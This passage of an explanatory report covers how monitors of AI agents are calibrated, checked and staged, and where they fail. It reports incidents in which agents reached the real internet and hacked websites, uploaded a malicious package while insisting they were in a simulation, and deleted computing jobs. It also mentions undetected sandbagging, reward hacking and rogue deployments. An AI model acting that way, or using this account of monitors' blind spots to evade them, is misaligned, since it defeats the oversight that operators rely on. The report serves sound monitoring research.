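The alert rate was therefore below 0.01%, at least a hundred times lower than Anthropic's 1%. But OpenAI counted only alerts above a certain severity, while Anthropic counted everything its monitor flagged before filtering, so the lower rate doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better or that its monitor was more accurate. The number of cases that people had to review was similar, at about 46 a week at OpenAI (a thousand alerts in five months) and about 50 at Anthropic.

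These figures also don't give the precision, which is the share of alerts that were correct. Alerts caused by deliberate tests may be correct, like those that Uber's security testers set off, but OpenAI would have to say how many of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and how many of the rest were real misbehaviour.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is useful evidence about what the monitor misses, but employees report only what they notice, so the monitor could still miss problems too subtle for them to see.

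### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's largest published search looked for agents that had reached the real internet during tests and done harm there. The company began in July 2026 with about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

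It then ran the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access rather than hostility. Among those, Claude found only the same four incidents of that severity, which together involved seven runs of a test.

Finding all four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search missed nothing. Even a search that missed half of all incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The four were also similar, since all happened in tests built by the same outside company, and other kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

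### Where precision can be estimated

Only two of these sources give both the number of flags and the number that proved correct.

| Monitor or search | Published result | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Search of contractors' chats | 62 flags, no clear misuse | 0% |
| First stage of the 481-million search | 9.2 million flags, seven runs in four incidents | Under one in a million for severe incidents |
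| Anthropic's second monitor of its agents | 1% of traffic flagged, 95% of flags discarded | At most 5%, if the discarded flags were false |
| Fable 5's biology classifier at launch | 85% fewer fallbacks after the update | At most about 15%, if the requests no longer blocked were harmless |
| OpenAI's monitor of its agents | About 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests | Unknown |

None of these sources gives the probability that the monitor attached to each flag, so a precision near zero doesn't necessarily show threat inflation. Anthropic's researchers may have known that 99 flags in 100 would be harmless and read them with that in mind. Readers can't tell whether the monitors overstate threats unless the companies publish the monitors' scores and severity ratings alongside what reviewers found.

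The reviewers can also be wrong. Anthropic uses monitors to check its training environments, the tasks it trains models on, for flaws such as ways to earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that people dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and that the flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Precision calculated from those verdicts would be too low. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, the company flagged over 10% of its environments and brought them back only after fixing them.

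### What the monitors missed

Some misbehaviour went undetected because no monitor was running. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its tests, and only after the tests had ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, responds to the company's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by pointing out that Anthropic hadn't noticed its models hacking real websites until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

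Monitoring of ordinary work was also incomplete. The August report describes an agent outside the monitored traffic that deleted a large number of computing jobs, which staff discovered only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this or to rule out something worse.

Other misses happened after a monitor had raised a flag. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, twice deleted large numbers of jobs by accident. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later filters, which exist to remove false alarms, prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

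A monitor can also have all the relevant information and still reach the wrong conclusion. In the most serious of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards) uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later tested new monitors on transcripts of the incidents. The monitors that judge agents' reasoning after the fact caught the others but would have missed this one, because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

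Monitors that can block an action before it happens did better. Anthropic's new ones reliably caught the behaviour, and the monitor built into its coding tool would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. But Anthropic tested these monitors on incidents it already knew about, so the results don't show how well they would handle unfamiliar ones.

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time may also miss an agent that deliberately does poor work, because any single poor result could be an ordinary failure. In April, Anthropic judged its monitors likely to catch most kinds of misaligned behaviour by coding agents, with the exception of deliberate underperformance.

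### What outside reviewers concluded

Outside reviewers have questioned whether the companies would notice everything their agents do. The nonprofit METR examined the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This doesn't mean that METR found such a deployment.

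In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to the security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic therefore raised the estimate as a precaution, not because it had taken a new measurement of its monitors.

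Anthropic reported in April that a METR staff member had also spent three weeks testing its monitoring directly and had found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic left details of the known weaknesses out of the public report, so readers can't judge from the published flag rates how much the monitors might miss.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security challenge 122 times using several models, with internet access deliberately enabled. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, a model took unauthorized action against real targets. If a monitor caught 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, about 89% of its flags would be correct at that rate, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary work where one transcript in 10,000 is bad. Most published flag rates come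 from ordinary work, so they are a poor guide to how far to trust a flag during a security test.

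## How should a monitor of AI systems be calibrated?

To calibrate a monitor, an operator decides what it should assess, converts its scores into probabilities, and sets a threshold based on the potential harm and the time reviewers have. Stronger monitors check the flagged cases, followed by people, and the response to each case depends on how likely the threat is. If a monitor is rewarded more for exaggerating threats, its scores will drift away from calibrated probabilities.

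### Decide what the monitor is judging

A single "suspicion" score mixes four questions: whether the action was unusual, whether it broke a rule, whether it caused harm, and whether the agent meant to cause harm. Nobody can calibrate such a score, because reviewers who answer different questions will disagree about which flags were correct. For the agent that deleted the login record to free disk space, the first three answers are arguably yes and the last is no.

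A monitor needs to score how unusual an event is separately from how likely it is to be an attack, because language models tend to treat unusual events as evidence of an attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models flagged many harmless events in computer logs. Judging by the models' explanations, they often did so because of strange file names or large amounts of activity.

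Checking a monitor's judgments of harm and permission separately shows which kind of mistake it makes. When Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its coding monitor had let through, the monitor had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the command. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Making such a monitor more sensitive to danger would not fix its mistakes about consent.

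A single severity scale can mix harm with intent. According to IT Brief UK, the top level of OpenAI's scale is for rare, serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. A devastating accident therefore has no obvious place on the scale. Anthropic instead tied harm scores to examples in its review of flagged coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

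Criminal courts have long separated acts from intent. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a system that predicts verdicts by checking whether the act fits the definition of a crime, whether it was justified, for example by self-defence, and whether the person was responsible. The system stops as soon as one check clears the defendant.

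A monitor could similarly consider intent only after finding that an action broke a rule or did harm. It could then give each possible cause a probability, with the total fixed at 100%, so that it could not raise the chance of sabotage without lowering the chance of another cause. For the deleted login record, it might report a 65% chance of overeagerness, 30% of an honest mistake, 3% of planted instructions and 2% of a misaligned model. The intent score will be the hardest to calibrate, though, because reviewers can rarely establish a motive.

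### Turn scores into probabilities

The next step is to compare the monitor's raw scores with what reviewers found, then fit a curve that converts each score into an estimated probability that the threat is real. The two usual methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. If s is the raw score, the calibrated probability is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

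The computer finds the values of a and b that make the reviewers' findings most likely. The number a sets how steeply the probability rises with the score, and b moves all the probabilities up or down. If the reviewed cases contain too high a share of threats, the base-rate correction described earlier changes only b.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of a real threat. It estimates that probability from the share of real threats at each score, and merges neighbouring scores when the higher one has the smaller share.

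Suppose a monitor assigns each case one of four probabilities, and reviewers investigate 100 cases at each probability. For Platt scaling in this example, s is the logarithm of the odds corresponding to the monitor's probability.

| Monitor's stated probability | Real threats in 100 cases | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 1 | 2% | 1.5% |
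| 90% | 6 | 7% | 6% |
| 95% | 20 | 19% | 20% |

The cases scored 80% contained fewer threats than those scored 70%, probably by chance. Isotonic regression therefore merged the two groups into one with 3 threats in 200 cases, while Platt scaling fitted a smooth curve through both.

Recent comparisons differ on whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression is better. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that both generally helped on mathematical questions, and that isotonic regression often helped more. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), the two gave similar results when there was plenty of data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combined the verdicts of several language-model judges, found Platt scaling the most robust default, because isotonic regression memorized the data when the scores took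 only a few distinct values.

Monitors that score cases out of 10 have that problem, and few operators have many confirmed threats to learn from. Platt scaling is therefore the safer first choice for most operators, since it has only two numbers to estimate.

A monitor's probabilities usually need some correction, because language models used as judges tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports this in a test of 14 models. In *HalluScan* (2026), a language model judged whether other models' answers contained invented claims, and its probabilities were off by 39 percentage points on average. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that safety classifiers built from language models are also miscalibrated, and that most corrections need labelled cases that an operator may not have.

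A well-calibrated monitor can still be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a model that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. For example, if one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that scores every transcript at 0.01% is calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the bad one. The best-calibrated detector in *HalluScan* came close to this, with probabilities off by only 8 points but an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance.

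### Set the threshold from costs and from time

An operator can set the threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm, or by working out how many cases reviewers have time to read. Suppose a calibrated monitor scores 10,000 sessions a day as follows.

| Probability of a threat | Sessions a day | Expected threats |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 |
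| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Almost zero | 8,750 | 0 |

If a miss does as much harm as 200 unnecessary checks, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is about 0.5%. The monitor should then flag the top 250 sessions, which contain about six threats. But if reviewers have time for only 50 sessions, the threshold has to be 5%, and they will find about four of the six threats.

The gap between the two thresholds measures the value of adding reviewers. Reading the other 200 sessions would find two more threats, preventing as much harm as 400 unnecessary checks would cause. That justifies hiring another reviewer or adding a second monitor to filter those sessions.

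The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If reviewers had time for 500 sessions, filling their day would mean reading 250 from the 0.1% group. On average, each of those checks would prevent only a fifth of the harm needed to justify it, so the reviewers should stop after the 250 flagged sessions and do other work.

With a fixed review budget, a monitor also catches a smaller share of threats as activity grows. When Canale made his simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks that detectors found with at most ten false alarms a day fell by half. A company whose agents do more work each month should expect to catch a smaller share of threats unless its monitor or its review team improves.

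The weights given to a monitor's false alarm rate and miss rate are easy to misread without knowing how common attacks are. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When setting the threshold, the researchers gave the false alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because harmless requests are far more common than attacks, a single false alarm could still count for much less than a single missed attack. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

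### Check in stages

Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, and people can review only a tiny share of what AI agents do. Operators therefore often use a cheap monitor to screen all activity, a stronger one to check what the first flags, and people to judge what remains.

Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad, and that each stage makes its mistakes independently of the others.

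| Stage | Bad transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Cheap monitor (flags 95% of bad, 5% of harmless) | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Stronger monitor (flags 90% of bad, 1% of harmless) | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| People (flag 90% of bad, 5% of harmless) | 77 | 25 | 75% |

Precision rises from 0.01% to 75%, but the stages together miss 23% of the bad transcripts, even though no stage misses more than 10% of those that reach it.

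The gain in precision is smaller when both monitors wrongly flag the same transcripts. If the stronger monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless transcripts that reached it instead of 1%, people would read about 5,100 transcripts instead of 590, and under 2% of them would be bad. Shared misses do less damage, because a bad transcript that the first monitor misses never reaches the second, so it makes no difference that the second would have missed it too.

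Two stages of a monitor can use the same model without sharing most of their errors. In Anthropic's coding monitor, the same model runs both stages and reads the same text except for the final instruction, but it reasons before deciding only in the second stage. The published error rates imply that the second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage blocked. They also imply that it clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage blocked, though this figure comes from a small sample.

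Combining monitors may help more when they work in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting Claude to help with weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

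Two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores, so a high probe score still raises it when the classifier's score is lower.

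Kramár and colleagues tested a design in which a probe decides clear cases and passes only uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Beyond a certain point, passing on more requests made the results worse, so the language model's verdict shouldn't always override the probe's.

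Human review is not necessarily the most reliable stage of monitoring. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, after Anthropic had replaced one command with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous command, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had already reviewed 50 or more requests.

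If reviewers in the example did as badly, the three stages would find 12 of the 100 bad transcripts instead of 77. Anthropic sells the monitor, and its testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment. Most of the commands they saw were also harmless. Reviewers who know that 15% of their cases are bad have more reason to look closely. The result is a good argument for putting people last, where they see few cases and a large share of those are bad.

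### Match the response to the probability

A monitor that can only block or allow has to treat a 3% chance of harm as if it were 0% or 90%. Milder responses, such as recording the case or asking the user a question, let a monitor act on weak evidence without doing much damage when it is wrong.

Suppose a harmful command would do damage equal to 1,000 minutes of lost work. Blocking it prevents all of the damage, but wastes 20 minutes if the command is harmless. Asking the user takes one minute and prevents 80% of the damage on average, since users sometimes approve harmful commands. Recording the command for later review takes almost no time but doesn't prevent any of the damage.

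If the monitor can only record or block a command, it should block when the chance of harm is above about 2%. If it can also ask, it should record when the chance is below about 0.1%, ask when it is between 0.1% and 9%, and block when it is above 9%. Being able to ask therefore reduces the number of harmless commands it blocks and lets it stop some harmful ones it would otherwise have let through.

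Anthropic's coding tool also reduces the harm from false alarms by giving the agent the reason when the monitor blocks a command, so the agent can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, the monitor can use a lower threshold than if each block ended the session. Anthropic designed the monitor to refuse a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, however harmless they look.

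A monitor can also gather new evidence by asking questions. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) tested a moderator that questions AI agents on a social network to uncover malicious intent. At a false alarm rate of about 5.5%, it identified 60% of malicious agents, while a simpler method that asked no questions identified 50%. But a malicious agent can lie, so when a coding agent does something odd, it is safer to ask the user a question such as "Did you want the login records deleted?"

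Each response should also depend on the score relevant to it. Blocking a command doesn't require evidence of intent, but taking a model out of service for sabotage, or accusing an employee of it, requires strong evidence of intent.

### Reward honest probabilities

Suppose a developer gives a monitor one point for each real threat it scores above 50%, with no penalty for high scores on harmless cases. If a case has a 5% chance of being a threat, a calibrated score of 5% earns nothing, while a score of 70% earns 0.05 points on average. The monitor therefore earns more points by overstating the threat.

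A scoring rule that takes points away for false alarms can still reward a monitor for exaggerating its probabilities. Suppose the monitor gains points equal to its stated probability when a case is a threat and loses the same number when it isn't. It then scores best on average by reporting 100% for every case that is more likely than not to be a threat and 0% for every other case.

A proper scoring rule is a reward or penalty under which the honest probability is the best report. The best-known one is the Brier score. If q is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless case, the penalty is (q − outcome)². For a case whose true probability is p, the average penalty is

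p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The monitor can't change the last term, and the term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p.

| Report on a case with a 5% chance | Average points, paid per threat found | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.4700 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a small language model to answer questions. The usual training gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, which encourages confident guessing. They subtracted the Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence from that reward. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p honestly, the average reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

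On the kind of question used in training, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 under the usual reward. Accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46. A monitor trained this way might also be well calibrated on familiar attacks but much less so on new ones.

A bonus for finding threats can undo the benefit of the Brier penalty. Suppose the developer keeps the penalty but also adds the monitor's stated probability to its score whenever a case proves to be a threat. The monitor then scores best on average by reporting 1.5 times the true probability (up to 100%), so it would report a 20% chance as 30% and a 60% chance as 90%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examined rewards for correct answers that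 vary with stated confidence, and found that models learned to exploit them.

The Brier score also does little to train a monitor to distinguish very unlikely threats from impossible ones. If a case has a 0.01% chance of being a threat, reporting 0% adds only a hundred-millionth of a point to the average penalty. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty for reporting 0% when the threat is real. Damani and colleagues warn that it can lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose, because the model can predict with near certainty that they are wrong. This warning doesn't apply to a monitor, which doesn't choose whether a case is a threat, but developers may still need to cap the penalty to keep training stable.

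Either score also requires verdicts on cases the monitor didn't flag. If the developer counts only flagged cases, a monitor that flags nothing gets no penalty.

### Ask for the best harmless explanation

Another possible safeguard is to have the monitor look for the best harmless explanation before it gives a verdict. *HESP* (2026) describes an alert about a sudden rise in failed logins and web errors. The cause might be someone trying stolen passwords, an authorized security scan, or an administration page accidentally exposed to the internet. Checking the page's settings would quickly confirm or rule out accidental exposure, but an investigator will check them only if they have thought of that explanation.

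The most detailed evidence on this safeguard comes from Jeong and Lee. Their system read case descriptions written from the prosecution's point of view, much as a monitor reads a transcript after someone has warned it about scheming. They added a "lawyer", the same language model with instructions to argue for the defence at each step. On one set of cases, adding the lawyer reduced the share of innocent defendants found guilty from 53% to 11%, but raised the share of guilty defendants acquitted from 4% to 34%.

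Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer "shifts where the decision boundary sits" rather than improving the reasoning. If that were its only effect, a monitor's operator could get the same result by raising the threshold. In the cases above, adding the lawyer lowered the sum of the two error rates from 57% to 45%, which suggests some real improvement. On another set of cases, it raised the sum from 41% to 45%. With a different language model, the lawyer increased wrongful convictions among real Korean acquittals from 37% to 46%.

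*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found similar evidence when it asked AI agents to estimate the probability that a completed coding task had succeeded. Telling them to search for bugs first reduced the average error in their estimates from 42 to 30 points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for Claude. Claude also got better at telling successes from failures, but the GPT model remained close to chance, so its improvement may have come mostly from giving lower estimates overall.

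Language models may also give a harmless explanation too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared Google's Gemma 3 with an ideal reasoner and found that Gemma's confidence dropped too far when it received advice against its first answer.

A monitor's explanation of an event should come with a way to check it. If the explanation is that a scheduled clean-up deleted the logs, someone can look for the schedule. Tsegai and colleagues require stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, because people may never look at a dismissed alert again. In their design, separate agents argue and judge, and the judging agent corrected 31 wrong verdicts without overturning a correct one.

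The monitored agent shouldn't supply the explanation itself. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its coding monitor reads a transcript, so the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something. The monitor did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when it could read the agent's messages and command results.

An operator can find out whether the step is worthwhile by comparing hit rates with and without it at the same false alarm rate. If the hit rates are the same, the step has only moved the threshold.

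### Does reducing false alarms hide real threats?

The objection is right about higher thresholds and second stages. Raising the threshold of an unchanged monitor never catches more threats and usually catches fewer, and a second stage can only discard cases that the first one flagged. But converting scores into probabilities doesn't hide threats by itself. Platt scaling and the base-rate correction keep the cases in the same order, and isotonic regression may create ties but doesn't reverse the order.

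The danger comes from keeping the old threshold after calibration. In the earlier table of stated probabilities, the monitor that assigned scores of up to 95% gives no case more than about 20% once calibrated. An operator who still flagged only cases above 70% would flag nothing, missing even the 20 real threats among the cases originally scored 95%.

Giving a monitor better information can reduce misses without making it more suspicious of everything. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's coding monitor and shared the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the monitor caught about half of those it would have missed before, and missed about 2% of those it would have caught. Anthropic didn't report how the change affected false alarms, so the added context may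 also have made the monitor somewhat more suspicious.

The objection is strongest when operators write exceptions for activity that has been harmless so far. Canale's rules were tuned to suppress alarms that went off during normal work. This made the detectors better at finding familiar attacks within the review budget, but cut their hit rate on new kinds of attack by two-thirds. An exception for one scheduled clean-up job in one folder is much safer than an exception for all log deletions. If the operator also keeps the suppressed cases, reviewers can search them when they learn of a new attack.

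## How can one check that a monitor is calibrated?

To check a monitor's calibration, reviewers investigate a sample of cases and compare what they find with the probabilities the monitor gave. A few dozen flagged cases are enough to expose gross exaggeration, but it can take thousands of cases to measure how many threats the monitor misses or to show that it almost never raises a false alarm. These checks all assume that the reviewers' verdicts are right.

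Kivlichan writes in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores from OpenAI's content classifier now "more accurately represent the probability" that something breaks a policy. Outsiders could test this claim by checking whether about 20% of posts scored 20% break one. The scores could be accurate for the traffic OpenAI tested but too high for a customer whose users break the rules less often, since the same evidence would then justify a lower score.

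### Reliability diagrams

The standard plot for checking calibration is the reliability diagram. An analyst sorts cases into bins by score, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and draws a bar for each bin showing the share of its cases that proved to be threats. If the monitor is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal, where the share equals the score. A bar that stops below the diagonal means the monitor overstated the threat in that bin.

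*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler, who published it in 1977, and explains how to reduce it to a single calibration error. Analysts take the gap between the average score and the actual share of threats in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases.

That weighting makes the number nearly useless when threats are rare. Suppose a monitor correctly scores 9,990 sessions at almost zero and scores the other ten at 90%, but only one of the ten is a threat. Its score for those ten is nine times the actual threat rate of 10%, a gap of 80 percentage points. But they make up only 0.1% of the sessions, so the overall error is a nearly perfect 0.08 points.

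Real data can be just as lopsided. *EVEREST* (2026) describes a system for forecasting rare events such as solar flares. One test covered 71,625 periods without a flare and 104 with one. The calibration error was 0.0097 for the periods without a flare and 0.4236 for the periods with one. Because so few periods had flares, an error that size on them would add only about 0.0006 to an average over all periods.

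Separating the cases by outcome, as this test did, also makes a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Such a forecaster gives many real flares a modest probability, because flares can't be predicted with certainty, so it will show a large error on any group of cases chosen because a flare occurred. Analysts can avoid this problem by sorting the cases by score instead.

The errors that the average hides are often exaggerations. *Calibrate* (2022) reports that as one class came to dominate the data, predictions of the rarer classes became more overconfident. *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) reports the same tendency and warns that opposite errors in one bin can cancel out. For example, a monitor might score both log deletions and copied passwords at 20%, when 5% of the deletions and 35% of the copied passwords are real threats.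 If there are equal numbers of each, the overall threat rate in the bin is 20%, which matches the score.

An analyst can avoid much of this by drawing a separate diagram for each kind of activity, including only scores near or above the threshold, and printing the number of cases beside each bar. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) propose a different measure in *TCE*. It uses a statistical test to judge how far the scores depart from the outcomes, and they designed its scale so that a shortage of threats wouldn't distort it.

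Even a bar with few cases can be informative if the scores are high. If each of the ten sessions scored 90% really had a 90% chance of being a threat, the chance of finding at most one threat among them would be about one in 100 million. Low scores are much harder to check. Among 1,000 sessions scored 0.1%, reviewers should expect one threat, but finding none or three wouldn't be surprising.

### How many harmless cases does a test need?

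If a monitor raises no false alarms in a test, its false alarm rate could still be above zero. Call the true rate f. The chance that n independent harmless cases all pass without a flag is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so

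f ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Harmless cases with no false alarm | Upper bound on the false alarm rate | False alarms a day at that rate, in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.005%, half the target in the last row, it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average in 30,000 cases and has only a 22% chance of raising none. After one false alarm, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer needs about 47,000 cases to show a rate below 0.01%. The cases also have to be independent, because 30,000 transcripts of the same nightly clean-up job provide little more evidence than one.

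An operator can find that many harmless cases fairly easily, because real traffic is almost entirely harmless. They can run the monitor on 30,000 real transcripts and have reviewers read only the ones it flags. If it flags none, the reviewers don't need to read any, since a few undetected threats would barely change the number of harmless cases.

The same rule applies to misses, but known threats are scarce. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of threats, a developer needs to test it on about 300 known threats, and it has to catch them all.

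### The threats nobody reviewed

Reviewers who read only the flagged cases can measure precision but not the hit rate or the false alarm rate. In the table of 1,000 sessions at the start, they would see only the nine threats and 50 harmless cases that the monitor flagged. From those cases, they would calculate a hit rate of 100%, when it is really 90%, and a false alarm rate of 100%, when it is really 5%.

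Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. The mistake used to be common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

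The solution is to also review a random sample of unflagged cases. Most unflagged cases are harmless, so reviewers learn more by sampling a larger share of the cases close to the threshold. Each reviewed case then represents the unreviewed cases at a similar distance from the threshold.

| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Threats found | Sessions each review stands for | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
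| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 800 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| All others | 95,000 | 950 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The estimated hit rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the reviewers had instead picked 800 sessions at random from all 99,000 unflagged ones, they would probably have found no threats and estimated a hit rate of 100%.

The estimate is still fragile because of the last row. By the 3/n rule, finding no threats in 950 sessions is consistent with as many as 300 threats among the 95,000, which would put the hit rate at about 9%. If the reviewers had found just one threat, it would have represented 100, and the estimated hit rate would have dropped from 60% to 20%. Simulations in the prostate paper also showed that statistical corrections work badly when a test has few known misses.

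*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops more refined versions of this weighting. These methods assume that nothing unrecorded affects which cases people check. An operator can guarantee this by choosing sessions at random, but not by relying on sessions that somebody happened to find odd.

A stronger classifier, like the one Anthropic uses to recheck flagged exchanges, could read far more of the unflagged cases than people can, but it might miss the same threats as the first monitor. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test's hit rate and false alarm rate both look better than they are when doctors check positive results with a superior method and negative results with a different one. To measure how many threats the stronger classifier misses, people could read a random sample of the unflagged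 cases it cleared.

### Estimating how common threats really are

The share of cases that a monitor flags is a poor estimate of the share that are threats, but it can be corrected if the monitor's error rates are known. Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and a the share of all cases flagged. Flags come either from threats or from harmless cases, so

a = b × h + (1 − b) × f

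Solving for b gives

b = (a − f) ÷ (h − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra. If a monitor flags 1.2% of cases and has a hit rate of 90%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.34% |
| 1.0% | 0.22% |
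| 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1.2% | 0 |

If the false alarm rate were 1.3%, the estimated base rate would be negative. A developer needs about 38,000 harmless cases to measure a false alarm rate of about 1% to within 0.1 points, and even then the base rate could be anywhere from 0.11% to 0.34%.

Reading some of the flags is much quicker. If the false alarm rate is 1.0%, about 17% of the flags are real threats, and if it is 1.2%, none are. A reviewer who reads 50 flags will find about eight threats in the first case and none in the second. Multiplying the share flagged by the precision and dividing by the hit rate gives the same estimate of 0.22% without using the false alarm rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is most useful when nobody can read the flags, for example because a company has published only a flag rate.

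### Correcting the verdicts of language models

The formula has attracted new interest because researchers now use language models to grade more answers than people have time to read. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share of positive verdicts overstates the true share when the true share is low and understates it when it is high. For a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the flag rate overstates the base rate whenever fewer than about 9% of cases are threats, because false alarms then outnumber misses.

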